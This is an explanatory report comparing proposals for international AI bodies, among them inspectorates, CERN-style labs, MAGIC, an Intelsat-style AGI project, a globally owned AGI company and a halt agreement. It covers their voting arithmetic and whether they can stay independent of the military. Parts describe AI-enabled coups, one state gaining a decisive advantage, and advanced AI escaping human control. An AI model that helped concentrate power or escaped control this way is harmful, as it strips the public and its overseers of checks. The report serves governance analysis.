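# International AI bodies: how they could be governed, and whether they can be independent of the military

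## What is an international AI body, and why does its tie to the military matter?

An international AI body is an organisation that several states set up or jointly own to study, regulate, inspect, own or build advanced AI. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed many such bodies since 2023. They usually have an older organisation in mind as a model, either the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

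The idea is now a subject of diplomacy. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders suggested a UN-backed institution to oversee the most capable models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In October, about 400 scientists called for a body to set containment standards (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). In November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

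As of early December 2026, no intergovernmental body is known to build or control frontier AI. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory that seven European states launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, EFAI does not yet legally exist and plans to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

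### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do essentially all economically useful mental work. The same system could draft a contract and then debug a bank's software, each about as well as a competent professional. Authors set the bar at different heights. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, takes AGI to mean human-level cognitive abilities. Superintelligence lies further on: AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase means much less in an American press statement than in a research paper.)

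A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but newer models have since overtaken it. A treaty that listed models by name would therefore go out of date quickly.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers often measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The seven EFAI states are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years, which equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, together they would perform 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, though real workloads fall short of a chip's top speed. Even a large total can be insufficient for a large training run, which needs many processors working together. Libnanews makes this point about the EFAI hours, and the founders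 have not yet announced where the processors will be.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files, and anyone who has these and enough compute can run the model without asking its developer. A thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. This is one reason to distinguish legal ownership from custody, which is the physical possession of data centres, chips and weights.

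A body's host state is the state where its offices, data centres or contractors are located. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, as Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), so China is its host state. A body can have more than one host state. If it kept its secretariat in Geneva and rented its data centres in Texas, both Switzerland and the United States would be hosts, and the American role would probably matter more.

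### What such a body might do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight functions that an international institution could perform, from supporting safety research to controlling the inputs to AI. Regrouping them into six, ordered roughly by how much the body itself has to possess, helps show who could end up holding advanced AI.

1. Assess the science. Experts from many countries report on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, much as the IPCC does for climate.
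2. Set standards. The body writes rules for developing and testing models, and governments or companies apply them. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air travel.
3. Inspect. Staff visit data centres, examine records and test models to find out whether developers are keeping the rules.
4. License. A developer has to get permission before it trains or releases a model.
5. Own. The body holds legal title to chips, weights or shares in a company. The IAEA's fuel bank is a small precedent: the agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which sits in a plant in Kazakhstan.
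6. Build. The body trains and runs AI systems, or pays contractors to do so.

Ho and colleagues group audits and licences under one function, monitoring compliance, but the two involve different powers. An inspector who finds a breach reports it for somebody else to act on, while a licensing authority can refuse permission before the work begins, provided that states back up the refusal.

This work can be divided among linked organisations. In the EFAI plan, a consortium of states pools the public computing time and owns the laboratory, while the laboratory hires the researchers, picks the projects and divides the computing time among them. *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* (Telecompaper) describes the venture as a lab for frontier models. Libnanews lists broader and vaguer research aims (models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation),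 so it is unclear whether the laboratory will ever train a frontier model.

For the military question, the most important distinction is between an inspectorate and an operator. An inspectorate checks whether others obey agreed rules and builds no AI systems, while an operator builds or runs them, either itself or through contractors. Nuclear history has examples of both. Under the American plans of 1946, nations would have surrendered atomic technology to an international organisation with, in Hatz's summary, a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear activities. That organisation would have been an operator. The IAEA, which came a decade later, leaves reactors in national hands and inspects them.

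A general who took over an operator by force would get working models and the chips to run them. That makes an operator a more valuable target than an inspectorate, where he would get only records and captive experts.

The difference between an inspectorate and an operator is not sharp. Inspection files would show where the large data centres are and how well their owners protect them, which is information with military value. One proposal that Hatz reviews, for example, would have rival powers deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure needed to build it. An inspectorate also has to run models to test them. If it keeps copies of the weights on its own machines, it takes on some of an operator's dangers even if it builds no models.

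### Why armies come into it

AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds security holes in a company's code so that engineers can fix them will also find them for an attacker. Nuclear technology is dual use as well, but a warhead and a power station are different objects, while a civilian AI product and a military one may be the same model weights with different instructions.

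Diplomats have so far discussed military and civilian AI separately. At the United Nations, talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 in an arms control forum in Geneva, while human rights bodies and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, took up other questions about AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described this history to Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Separate forums work for talks, but a body that owned a frontier model could not divide the model into military and civilian parts in the same way.

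The leading powers are also not planning to keep AI out of their armed forces. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement limits how armies use AI but still allows them to use it.

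### The monopoly on force, and three fears about it

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may still use force, but only as far as the state's law permits. For example, a householder can defend herself and a shop can hire guards.

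People normally consider this monopoly a good thing because without an authority that can overpower every armed band, families and businesses arm themselves or hire someone who is armed. Court judgments then bind only those too weak to ignore them. Under a working monopoly, a poor tenant can win a case against a rich landlord and expect the bailiffs to enforce the ruling.

But Weber was describing states, and his definition fits a harsh state as well as a mild one if its subjects broadly accept its right to rule. The benefits also depend on the law binding the people who give the orders, on those people being able to lose office, and on the orders passing through many people. Without legitimacy and these conditions, there is only a bare monopoly on force, in which one actor commands violence that no one else within a territory, or in the world, can resist. Advanced AI raises three separate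 fears of that outcome.

**Capture inside a state.** A president, a general or a company's leadership might take over the state's monopoly and keep it. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. If AI systems could fly the drones, read the intercepted messages and run the ministries, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate. The understanding that Bessent described would do little to prevent this, since one loyal officer at a console would satisfy a rule that a human must be involved. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has warned that power is moving from states "to a small number of companies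 and persons", as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He was speaking of power in general, though, and a company can have enormous economic power without being able to overthrow a government.

**One state could come to dominate the others**, even if its government acts lawfully at home. The danger is that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to. Guterres also warned that only two countries and a handful of firms can turn AI into a weapon. States can suspect an international body of serving such dominance. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for atomic energy because it looked like a way to cement American nuclear superiority. Dwan recalls a milder suspicion in recent UN negotiations, where some developing countries asked whether talk of AI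 "safety" was a way to deny them access.

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anybody having planned one. This could follow a large enough intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. Neighbouring countries may shelter a tyranny's exiles or resist its armies, but a world body with irresistible force would have no neighbours to check it. The argument depends on the explosion being large. Forethought concludes from it that a coalition of democratic governments should build AGI under explicitly interim arrangements, and should give outsiders major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty.

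Moving frontier AI out of one country and into a common institution should ease the fear of national dominance, but for the same reason it makes an unchecked world body easier to imagine.

### Four meanings of "independent of the military"

Keeping the body independent of the military seems like a natural safeguard against all three. But "independent" can mean at least four things here, and a body can be independent in one sense but not the others.

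Independence from the military can mean that a body does no military work, so its staff design no weapons and take on no defence projects. This rule limits what the staff do, but not who uses their results. EFAI's founders say they want open science, but they have not yet fixed the licences for the laboratory's models or their weights. If a laboratory publishes its weights, any army with enough compute can run them, however peaceful the laboratory's research programme.

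A stricter body would keep the model weights to itself, sell access, and refuse armed forces as customers. Forethought expects AGI to serve mainly commercial purposes, and if so, an operator might give up defence sales without losing most of its income. It would be hard to know which customers were doing military work, because a logistics company with an ordinary account may be moving parcels or ammunition.

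Independence can also mean that no defence ministry funds the body, appoints its director or gives it orders. A university department with a defence grant for basic mathematics is not independent in this sense, even though it does no weapons work. A civilian agency that supplies an air force for a fee but takes no instructions from it might count as independent.

In the last, physical sense, a body is independent of the military if no army can seize it, its machines or its model weights. Charters and budgets cannot secure this. The founding agreement of the Shanghai organisation calls it independent, and treaties commonly forbid a host government to enter such premises without consent, but these promises hold only while the host chooses to keep them. Being seized might be bearable for an organisation that works on cooperation and governance. If the body operates a superintelligent model in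 its own data centre, however, a seizure could decide who holds the monopoly on force. The body could employ guards, but a force strong enough to stop an army would itself be an army, and somebody would have to command it.

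## What kinds of body have been proposed?

Earlier versions of most designs now under discussion appeared in papers from 2023. Ho and colleagues, whose list of functions is the basis for the six tasks above, also grouped those functions into four model institutions. They offered the models as a contribution to an early debate and left open whether a new or existing body should fill each role.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring governments' experts to a common position on what advanced AI can do and how to manage the risks. The IPCC is the pattern. The science is still thin, and members might politicise the findings.
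- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help countries apply them. It might also check compliance, as the IAEA does. Standards could easily lag behind the technology, and it is unclear what would induce countries to join.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that gives poorer countries access to cutting-edge AI, and perhaps develops some itself. One precedent is Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. Another is the Atomic Development Authority, the operator that the American plans of 1946 would have created.
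- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers and the access to models that they need for safety work. CERN is the precedent here. AI companies might refuse access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

Ho and colleagues warn that dual use could prevent the Collaborative from distributing its systems widely. They also point out that states already control one of AI's inputs. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making machines to China. The 2023 paper mentions these export controls only briefly, but a more detailed plan written a year later depends on them.

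### An inspectorate with control of chips behind it

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) links four institutions: national regulation, an international inspectorate, an agreement on chip exports, and a joint project to build frontier AI.

The plan starts with national governments. A company would have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later the government might require a risk assessment, and eventually it might have to approve the run in advance and test the model before release. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. He counted a 2023 US executive order among the foundations of this regime, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the first step now looks harder than it did when Belfield wrote.

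An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules. It would write common safeguards, monitor compliance, and help countries get access to frontier AI and its benefits. Belfield wants it to monitor individual firms and data centres. He contrasts this with the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the civil aviation body does.

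The agency would acquire its powers slowly. Its staff could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. Remote checks could follow, in which a chip's response to a cryptographic challenge would show whether it was in use, but not what it was computing. Visits to data centres would come last. Belfield does not expect AI inspectors to gain access quickly, because the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model text for inspections.

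He would like all the main AI powers to take part, but thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely. The United States and China distrust each other, China objects to the export controls, and American allies fear Chinese espionage. Such an agency could harmonise its members' rules, but it could not tell them what China, their main competitor, was doing.

States have little reason to obey an inspectorate if they can ignore it without consequences. The plan therefore includes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Parties would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks this could work because a handful of companies dominate the supply chain and stockpiled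 chips lose their value as newer generations come out.

Belfield quotes the article of the IAEA's statute under which the agency must ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". His draft mandate for the AI agency repeats the article's language about peace, health and prosperity but, oddly, replaces the military clause with a duty to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure manner. An army that trained a model in a well-guarded data centre and passed the safety tests would meet that standard. A clause like the IAEA's would also have been awkward to combine with Belfield's fourth institution, a joint development project that he compares to a fighter aircraft programme.

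### One name for several institutions

People often call a joint development project a "CERN for AI", but earlier writers had not agreed on the organisation's form, function or purpose. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) therefore sorts the competing visions into five concepts. RAND suggests comparing them using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that considers how rivals, newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers limit what an organisation can gain.

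The writers disagree about which features of CERN to copy. Ho and colleagues would pool equipment and researchers for safety work. Belfield would copy the sharing of large fixed costs. CERN's members jointly pay for particle accelerators that no small country could afford, and he expects the computers for frontier AI to become similarly expensive. But he considers CERN a poor guide in other respects. Its research has little military significance, so geopolitical rivals could work on it together, whereas frontier AI is arguably a strategic asset.

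*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) uses the comparison in a third, much more radical way, citing CERN as a case where concentrating equipment in one place gives an organisation exclusive control over that equipment. Support for a "CERN for AI" could therefore mean support for a safety institute, a shared computing centre, or the only facility in the world allowed to build AGI.

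### A single laboratory for the whole world

The last of these, MAGIC, is meant to reduce the risk that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Hausenloy and colleagues would put all advanced development into one facility and make it illegal everywhere else. They reject inspecting systems after companies have built them, because a model may become dangerous during training.

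To enforce the ban, each signatory would order the cloud companies in its territory to refuse any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 took about twenty times that much, so nobody outside the facility could legally have repeated its training run. Cloud companies already record the size of training runs for business reasons, which would make the rule easier to apply at first. To sustain it, members would have to track AI chips and deny them to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow AI systems would still be allowed.

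Inside the facility, researchers would start from models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would move on to more capable systems only after showing that the existing ones were safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence so far that such designs can be built.

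Membership would be open to every country. The paper suggests that the United States and China could champion the project with an initial coalition, and that it should be based somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results in fields such as medicine. Later, if the researchers judged more general systems safe enough, members could also deploy them and share the profits.

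Hausenloy and colleagues model much of their proposed laboratory's security on weapons programmes. They would isolate the hardware from the internet, as they say nuclear weapons systems are, and they cite the Manhattan Project to show that 130,000 people can keep a secret. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for leaking secrets. The laboratory would check that its results posed no safety risks before releasing them. That check might catch instructions for making a pathogen, but on its own it would not stop a member's defence ministry from using an approved general-purpose model to plan a military campaign.

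The paper is an initial proposal and does not discuss whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce one. It acknowledges that a single centre could slow safety research by narrowing the range of approaches, and it suggests a variant with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued for a similar network of publicly governed labs. ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti went on to lead, still proposes an international laboratory, which it calls GUARD.

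### Projects run by a coalition

Most later authors proposed a club of democracies led by the United States instead of a laboratory open to every country. Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage. Others would let China join, but on terms the founders had already set.

The philosopher William MacAskill takes that second view in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he labels work in progress and does not plan to develop further. He models his project on Intelsat, a consortium of states that built a global satellite communications network and gave its members votes roughly in line with their investment. "Intelsat for AGI" would first develop AGI and then superintelligence. He sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must also be cheaper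 than human workers at every level of expertise.

MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from two things. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, so it could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. The project would also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, because its partners would fear being dominated themselves and demand checks on its power.

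The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it off the founding list so that China will be more willing to join later. Other governments and large companies could buy shares, but companies would get no votes. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop its AI. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to one nation deciding everything.

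It is not entirely clear how much AI training the project would forbid elsewhere. In MacAskill's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty would let a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the model is not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times the one suggested for MAGIC, partly because frontier models grew so much between the two proposals, and the project could revise it as algorithms improve. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they stayed below the limit and did not attack members. They would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some models. Forethought proposes excluding all other non-members from trade in AI.

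No clause in the draft treaty bars military use. The closest is a commitment not to use AI to violate any country's national sovereignty or to persecute people at home. A defence ministry could keep this commitment and still use the project's models to run its supply lines, read intercepted messages or aim its air defences. The treaty also lists the commitment among the benefits for countries in good standing, which it denies to all other countries. Read literally, the treaty would therefore take away a state's promise that others would not use AI to violate its sovereignty if the project itself judged that the state had trained a large model without permission. MacAskill may not have intended this, as he describes the text as a plain-English draft and expects many of its details to be wrong.

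MacAskill also hopes that a project with a secure lead would be under less pressure to develop dangerous military applications, and could speed up the uses of AI that matter least for military power. The treaty does not require the project to avoid the former or speed up the latter. It does provide for limits on the AI's guiding principles, which should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If engineers could make that work, it would be a direct obstacle to a coup.

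Belfield's version is a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". Its members would be the United States, Canada, Australia, and democratic allies in Europe and East Asia, along with chip-makers, cloud companies and AI developers. In a pilot, they would buy the next generation of chips, build one large computing cluster and train one frontier model on it. If that went well, they would pay for a bigger cluster, and so on with each generation. The partnership would get the first claim on the newest chips, and perhaps eventually the only claim, so private developers would have to join it or settle for smaller models. No law would prohibit rival projects in member states.

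He ranks this allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he says the field has reached no consensus on them.

In that ranking, Belfield calls a project "peaceful" if it does not run an excessive risk of instability or violent conflict, for example by alarming a rival into attacking. This definition does not depend on who uses the AI, so the armed forces of every member could rely on the partnership's models and the project would still count as peaceful. He thinks the partnership most closely resembles the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost while the United States got the first access and the greatest defence benefit. American national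 security agencies would also guard the partnership's buildings, networks and staff.

Belfield argues that such a project would be less threatening because it would make a surprise attack harder. A rival might fear that one national leader could secretly decide to strike first with advanced AI. In a joint project, he says, that leader would have to win over allies and companies in secret, which is difficult. But this only works if their agreement is necessary, and elsewhere in the paper he expects the US government to make the main decisions itself and merely notify or consult its partners. The partners could object or withdraw, but if the US only had to tell them afterwards, a rival would have much less reason to feel safe.

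### Companies with owners around the world

Treaties take years to negotiate, and some researchers expect AGI sooner than that. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, therefore proposes leaving development to companies and making it easy for people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. These companies would be international bodies only in a loose sense, because their shareholders would come from many countries but no group of states would found them.

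His main example is AGI Corp, a publicly listed company based in the United States. Private investors and sovereign wealth funds from any country, including America's rivals, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The US government can still regulate the company as usual and block unsafe products, but it promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell.

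Bostrom considers letting either one company or several build AGI, and doesn't favor either version. With several, the arrangement would be close to the present one. With only one, the host government might license nobody else, make it hard for competitors to get chips, and waive competition law so that AGI Corp could buy them up.

He has two main reasons for preferring shares to a treaty organisation. Property law and company law are old and familiar, so he thinks they may survive the pressure of an AI boom better than a new treaty organisation would. Share ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal motive to resist a seizure of the company. He doubts that an international organisation could keep up with private competitors or keep its secrets if it recruited from nearly 200 countries. He concedes that China might agree to close its own projects in favour of a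 joint one, but not in favour of an American company.

Bostrom discusses military use at more length than the other authors, and he does not try to prevent it. He expects a sufficiently capable AGI to be very useful to an army even if it was not designed for war, and he thinks a host government would plausibly want full access to the best systems once they mattered for national security. He illustrates how that might work with Lockheed Martin and other American defence contractors. The US government usually owns no stake in them, but it is their main customer, issues their security clearances, places officials in their plants and can order them to put its contracts first.

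AGI Corp could in principle refuse to sell to armed forces, since it chooses its own products and customers, but a government with those powers would be hard to refuse. The government could also stop the company from selling its best systems abroad. A Brazilian pension fund might then own part of the company and collect dividends from a model that no one in Brazil was allowed to use. Bostrom accepts that rival states would probably continue their own AGI projects for this reason, though perhaps with less urgency than if they had no stake in the company. Governments that wanted firmer assurances could add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts.

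### An agreement to stop

All the operators described so far are meant to build AGI, with varying degrees of care. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that states halt this work, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, think that nobody knows how to build AGI safely and that a joint project would not change this.

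The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. A technical body would manage the restrictions day to day. The coalition would aim for worldwide membership because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

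The agreement bans everyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and training below 10^22 is not controlled. Further training of existing models is limited to 10^23 FLOP. The MAGIC paper also sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP for training, but lets one laboratory exceed it.

To enforce these limits, states would find the world's AI chips and supervise every large group. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which would have been worth about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice. They could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in just over a week. The chip rule would therefore work well against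 the forbidden training runs but poorly against the smaller runs that only need approval.

The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 240 times as much computation today. Hausenloy and colleagues saw the same problem in 2023 and proposed continually lowering the limit. The newer paper reasons that this would eventually require inspectors to monitor people's home computers, and concludes that it is better to restrict research into more efficient methods. The researchers who could do such work probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so it is conceivable to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

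The agreement's first article commits each state not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". This binds governments as well as companies, so an army could not run its own superintelligence project. The definitions are based on a system's capabilities and the amount of computation used to train it, and do not distinguish between military and civilian systems. The agreement relies on satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence to find hidden chips, so national security services would also have a role. An organisation barred from working with any such services could not verify the halt in this way.

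Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to their proposal. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new surveillance powers. They answer the last concern by arguing that the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. If superintelligence is a long way off, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

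The halt is meant to end some day. Possible conditions for lifting it include a long record of success in making AI systems safe and the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. States that met those conditions would then have a joint project, and would still have to agree on who should govern it.

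## Who would hold the votes?

Voting rules would matter more in a body that builds AGI than in most international organisations, because the builders would have to choose the principles that the AGI follows. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) expects the project's governing board to make the final decisions about these principles by default, including how to handle unclear cases and later changes. A government that could outvote the rest of the board could therefore decide how the AGI behaved towards everyone. Members of an inspectorate would vote on smaller matters, such as whom to inspect and where to set a limit on training.

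### What voting rules protect and block

Under one state, one vote, all members count equally, as in the UN General Assembly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote there as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Forethought calculates that under this rule about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The rule protects small states from large ones, but it also lets a majority of states that contribute little spend the money of the few that contribute most, and those few may stay out as a result.

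Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, for example because they invest more. This protects the big contributors, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a simple majority decides. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so the state with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others. If the votes were 51, 47 and 2, the state with 51 could decide everything alone, and the state with 47 would have no more power than the state with 2.

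A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds. With a two-thirds threshold, just over a third of the votes can block a proposal, which protects minorities but also makes bad rules harder to repeal. A veto lets a single member block a proposal. This makes powerful states more willing to join, because the body cannot act against their vital interests, but it also lets one government paralyse the body.

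Supermajority rules and vetoes both favour whatever happens when members fail to agree. A member with a veto can block a model's release if the project has to vote before releasing it, or keep a model running if the project has to vote before withdrawing it.

### Intelsat's rules

Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill models his project, combined several of these devices. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted weighted votes to preserve its dominance. It negotiated with a small group of allies rather than through the UN, where it expected developing countries to favour one nation, one vote and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc to strengthen their position.

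The interim agreement of August 1964 gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The negotiators set these shares using estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which increased the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Newcomers could together receive at most 17 per cent, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion.

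Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent, but reducing a 60.1 per cent share by 17 per cent gives 49.9 per cent, just short of a majority. A starting share of 61 per cent would give 50.6 per cent.

According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States could supply alone. For fourteen other kinds of decision, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. These included decisions on the type of satellite system, budgets, charges to users, large contracts and launches.

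Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed at least one European member. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, such as the budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites. The three non-European allies could then supply exactly enough votes, until new members diluted their shares. Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. The United States could permanently block any of the fourteen decisions because it had more votes than all the other members combined.

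The quorum also gave the smaller members some protection. A meeting was valid only if the members present had at least 8.5 points more than the largest member, so the United States could not meet alone and pass decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The formal rules may still have influenced these decisions, because everyone knew what would happen if they failed to agree.

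The permanent rules came into force in February 1973 and considerably reduced American power. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) reproduces them. Governments met in an assembly where each had one vote. The investors, which could be governments or telecommunications companies, met separately, also with one vote each. A board of about 20 governors ran the business and had weighted votes, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them. The other governors shared any excess equally.

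The board could pass a substantive proposal with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes they held. On a board of 20, therefore, 17 small investors could overrule the United States and two allies. The United States needed the support of three other governors to be sure of blocking a proposal.

### The arithmetic of a coalition for AGI

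The proposal MacAskill wrote for Forethought is closer to the interim rules than to the permanent ones. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

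The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including the AI's guiding principles, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). However, MacAskill's draft treaty contains only the condition about votes.

Whether that omission matters depends on which equity carries votes, and the proposal leaves this unclear. For example, the proposal gives equity to non-members in good standing, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table shows how much this changes the American position.

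| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' only (67 points) | 77.6% | Nothing |
| The founders' and that of countries in good standing, before any sales (77 points) | 67.5% | Nothing |
| All of it (100 points) | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All of it except 22 points that companies own (78 points) | 66.7% | Nothing |

If only the founders vote, the United States could use the draft treaty's two-thirds rule to rewrite the AI's principles, or the treaty itself, without any partner's consent. Under the proposal, it would still have to persuade five other founders.

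If all the equity carries votes, the partners have more influence. The United States would be 14.7 points short of two thirds. To get those points from the founders alone, it would need nearly all of them to agree, because they hold only 15. It could also seek votes from countries that had bought shares. But if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points on sale, and those shares were not counted, the United States would again have two thirds by itself and would not need the partners' votes.

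Adding the missing condition to the treaty would solve most of this problem, because any four founders could then block a major decision. The treaty could instead copy Intelsat and set the required majority relative to the largest member's vote. The United States would then always need some votes from other countries, however the other shares changed. The draft has no quorum, so it could also adopt Intelsat's.

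Neither change would help a partner that wanted the project to stop. The list of major decisions does not include pausing training or withdrawing a model already in use, so these would presumably be ordinary decisions. The United States could stop the work quickly, which is useful in an emergency, but it could also outvote all its partners if they wanted to stop.

### Fixed weights and interim rules

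Forethought argues against allocating votes by population, as happens within a democracy, because AGI could make very rapid population growth possible, either through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot child-rearers. A country could then gain control of the project by multiplying its people. Fixed voting weights remove this incentive. MacAskill's plan makes a small exception by tying 5 per cent of the equity to population, but the treaty could fix the census date so that later growth wouldn't count.

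Fixed weights could entrench today's powers. A country that was rich and made chips in the 2020s might keep its votes even when most of the world's people and wealth were elsewhere. Forethought concedes that the weights could eventually become "very disproportionate", but argues that the arrangement should be temporary, since people will be better able to design permanent rules after more thought and with advanced AI to help them. MacAskill's draft calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

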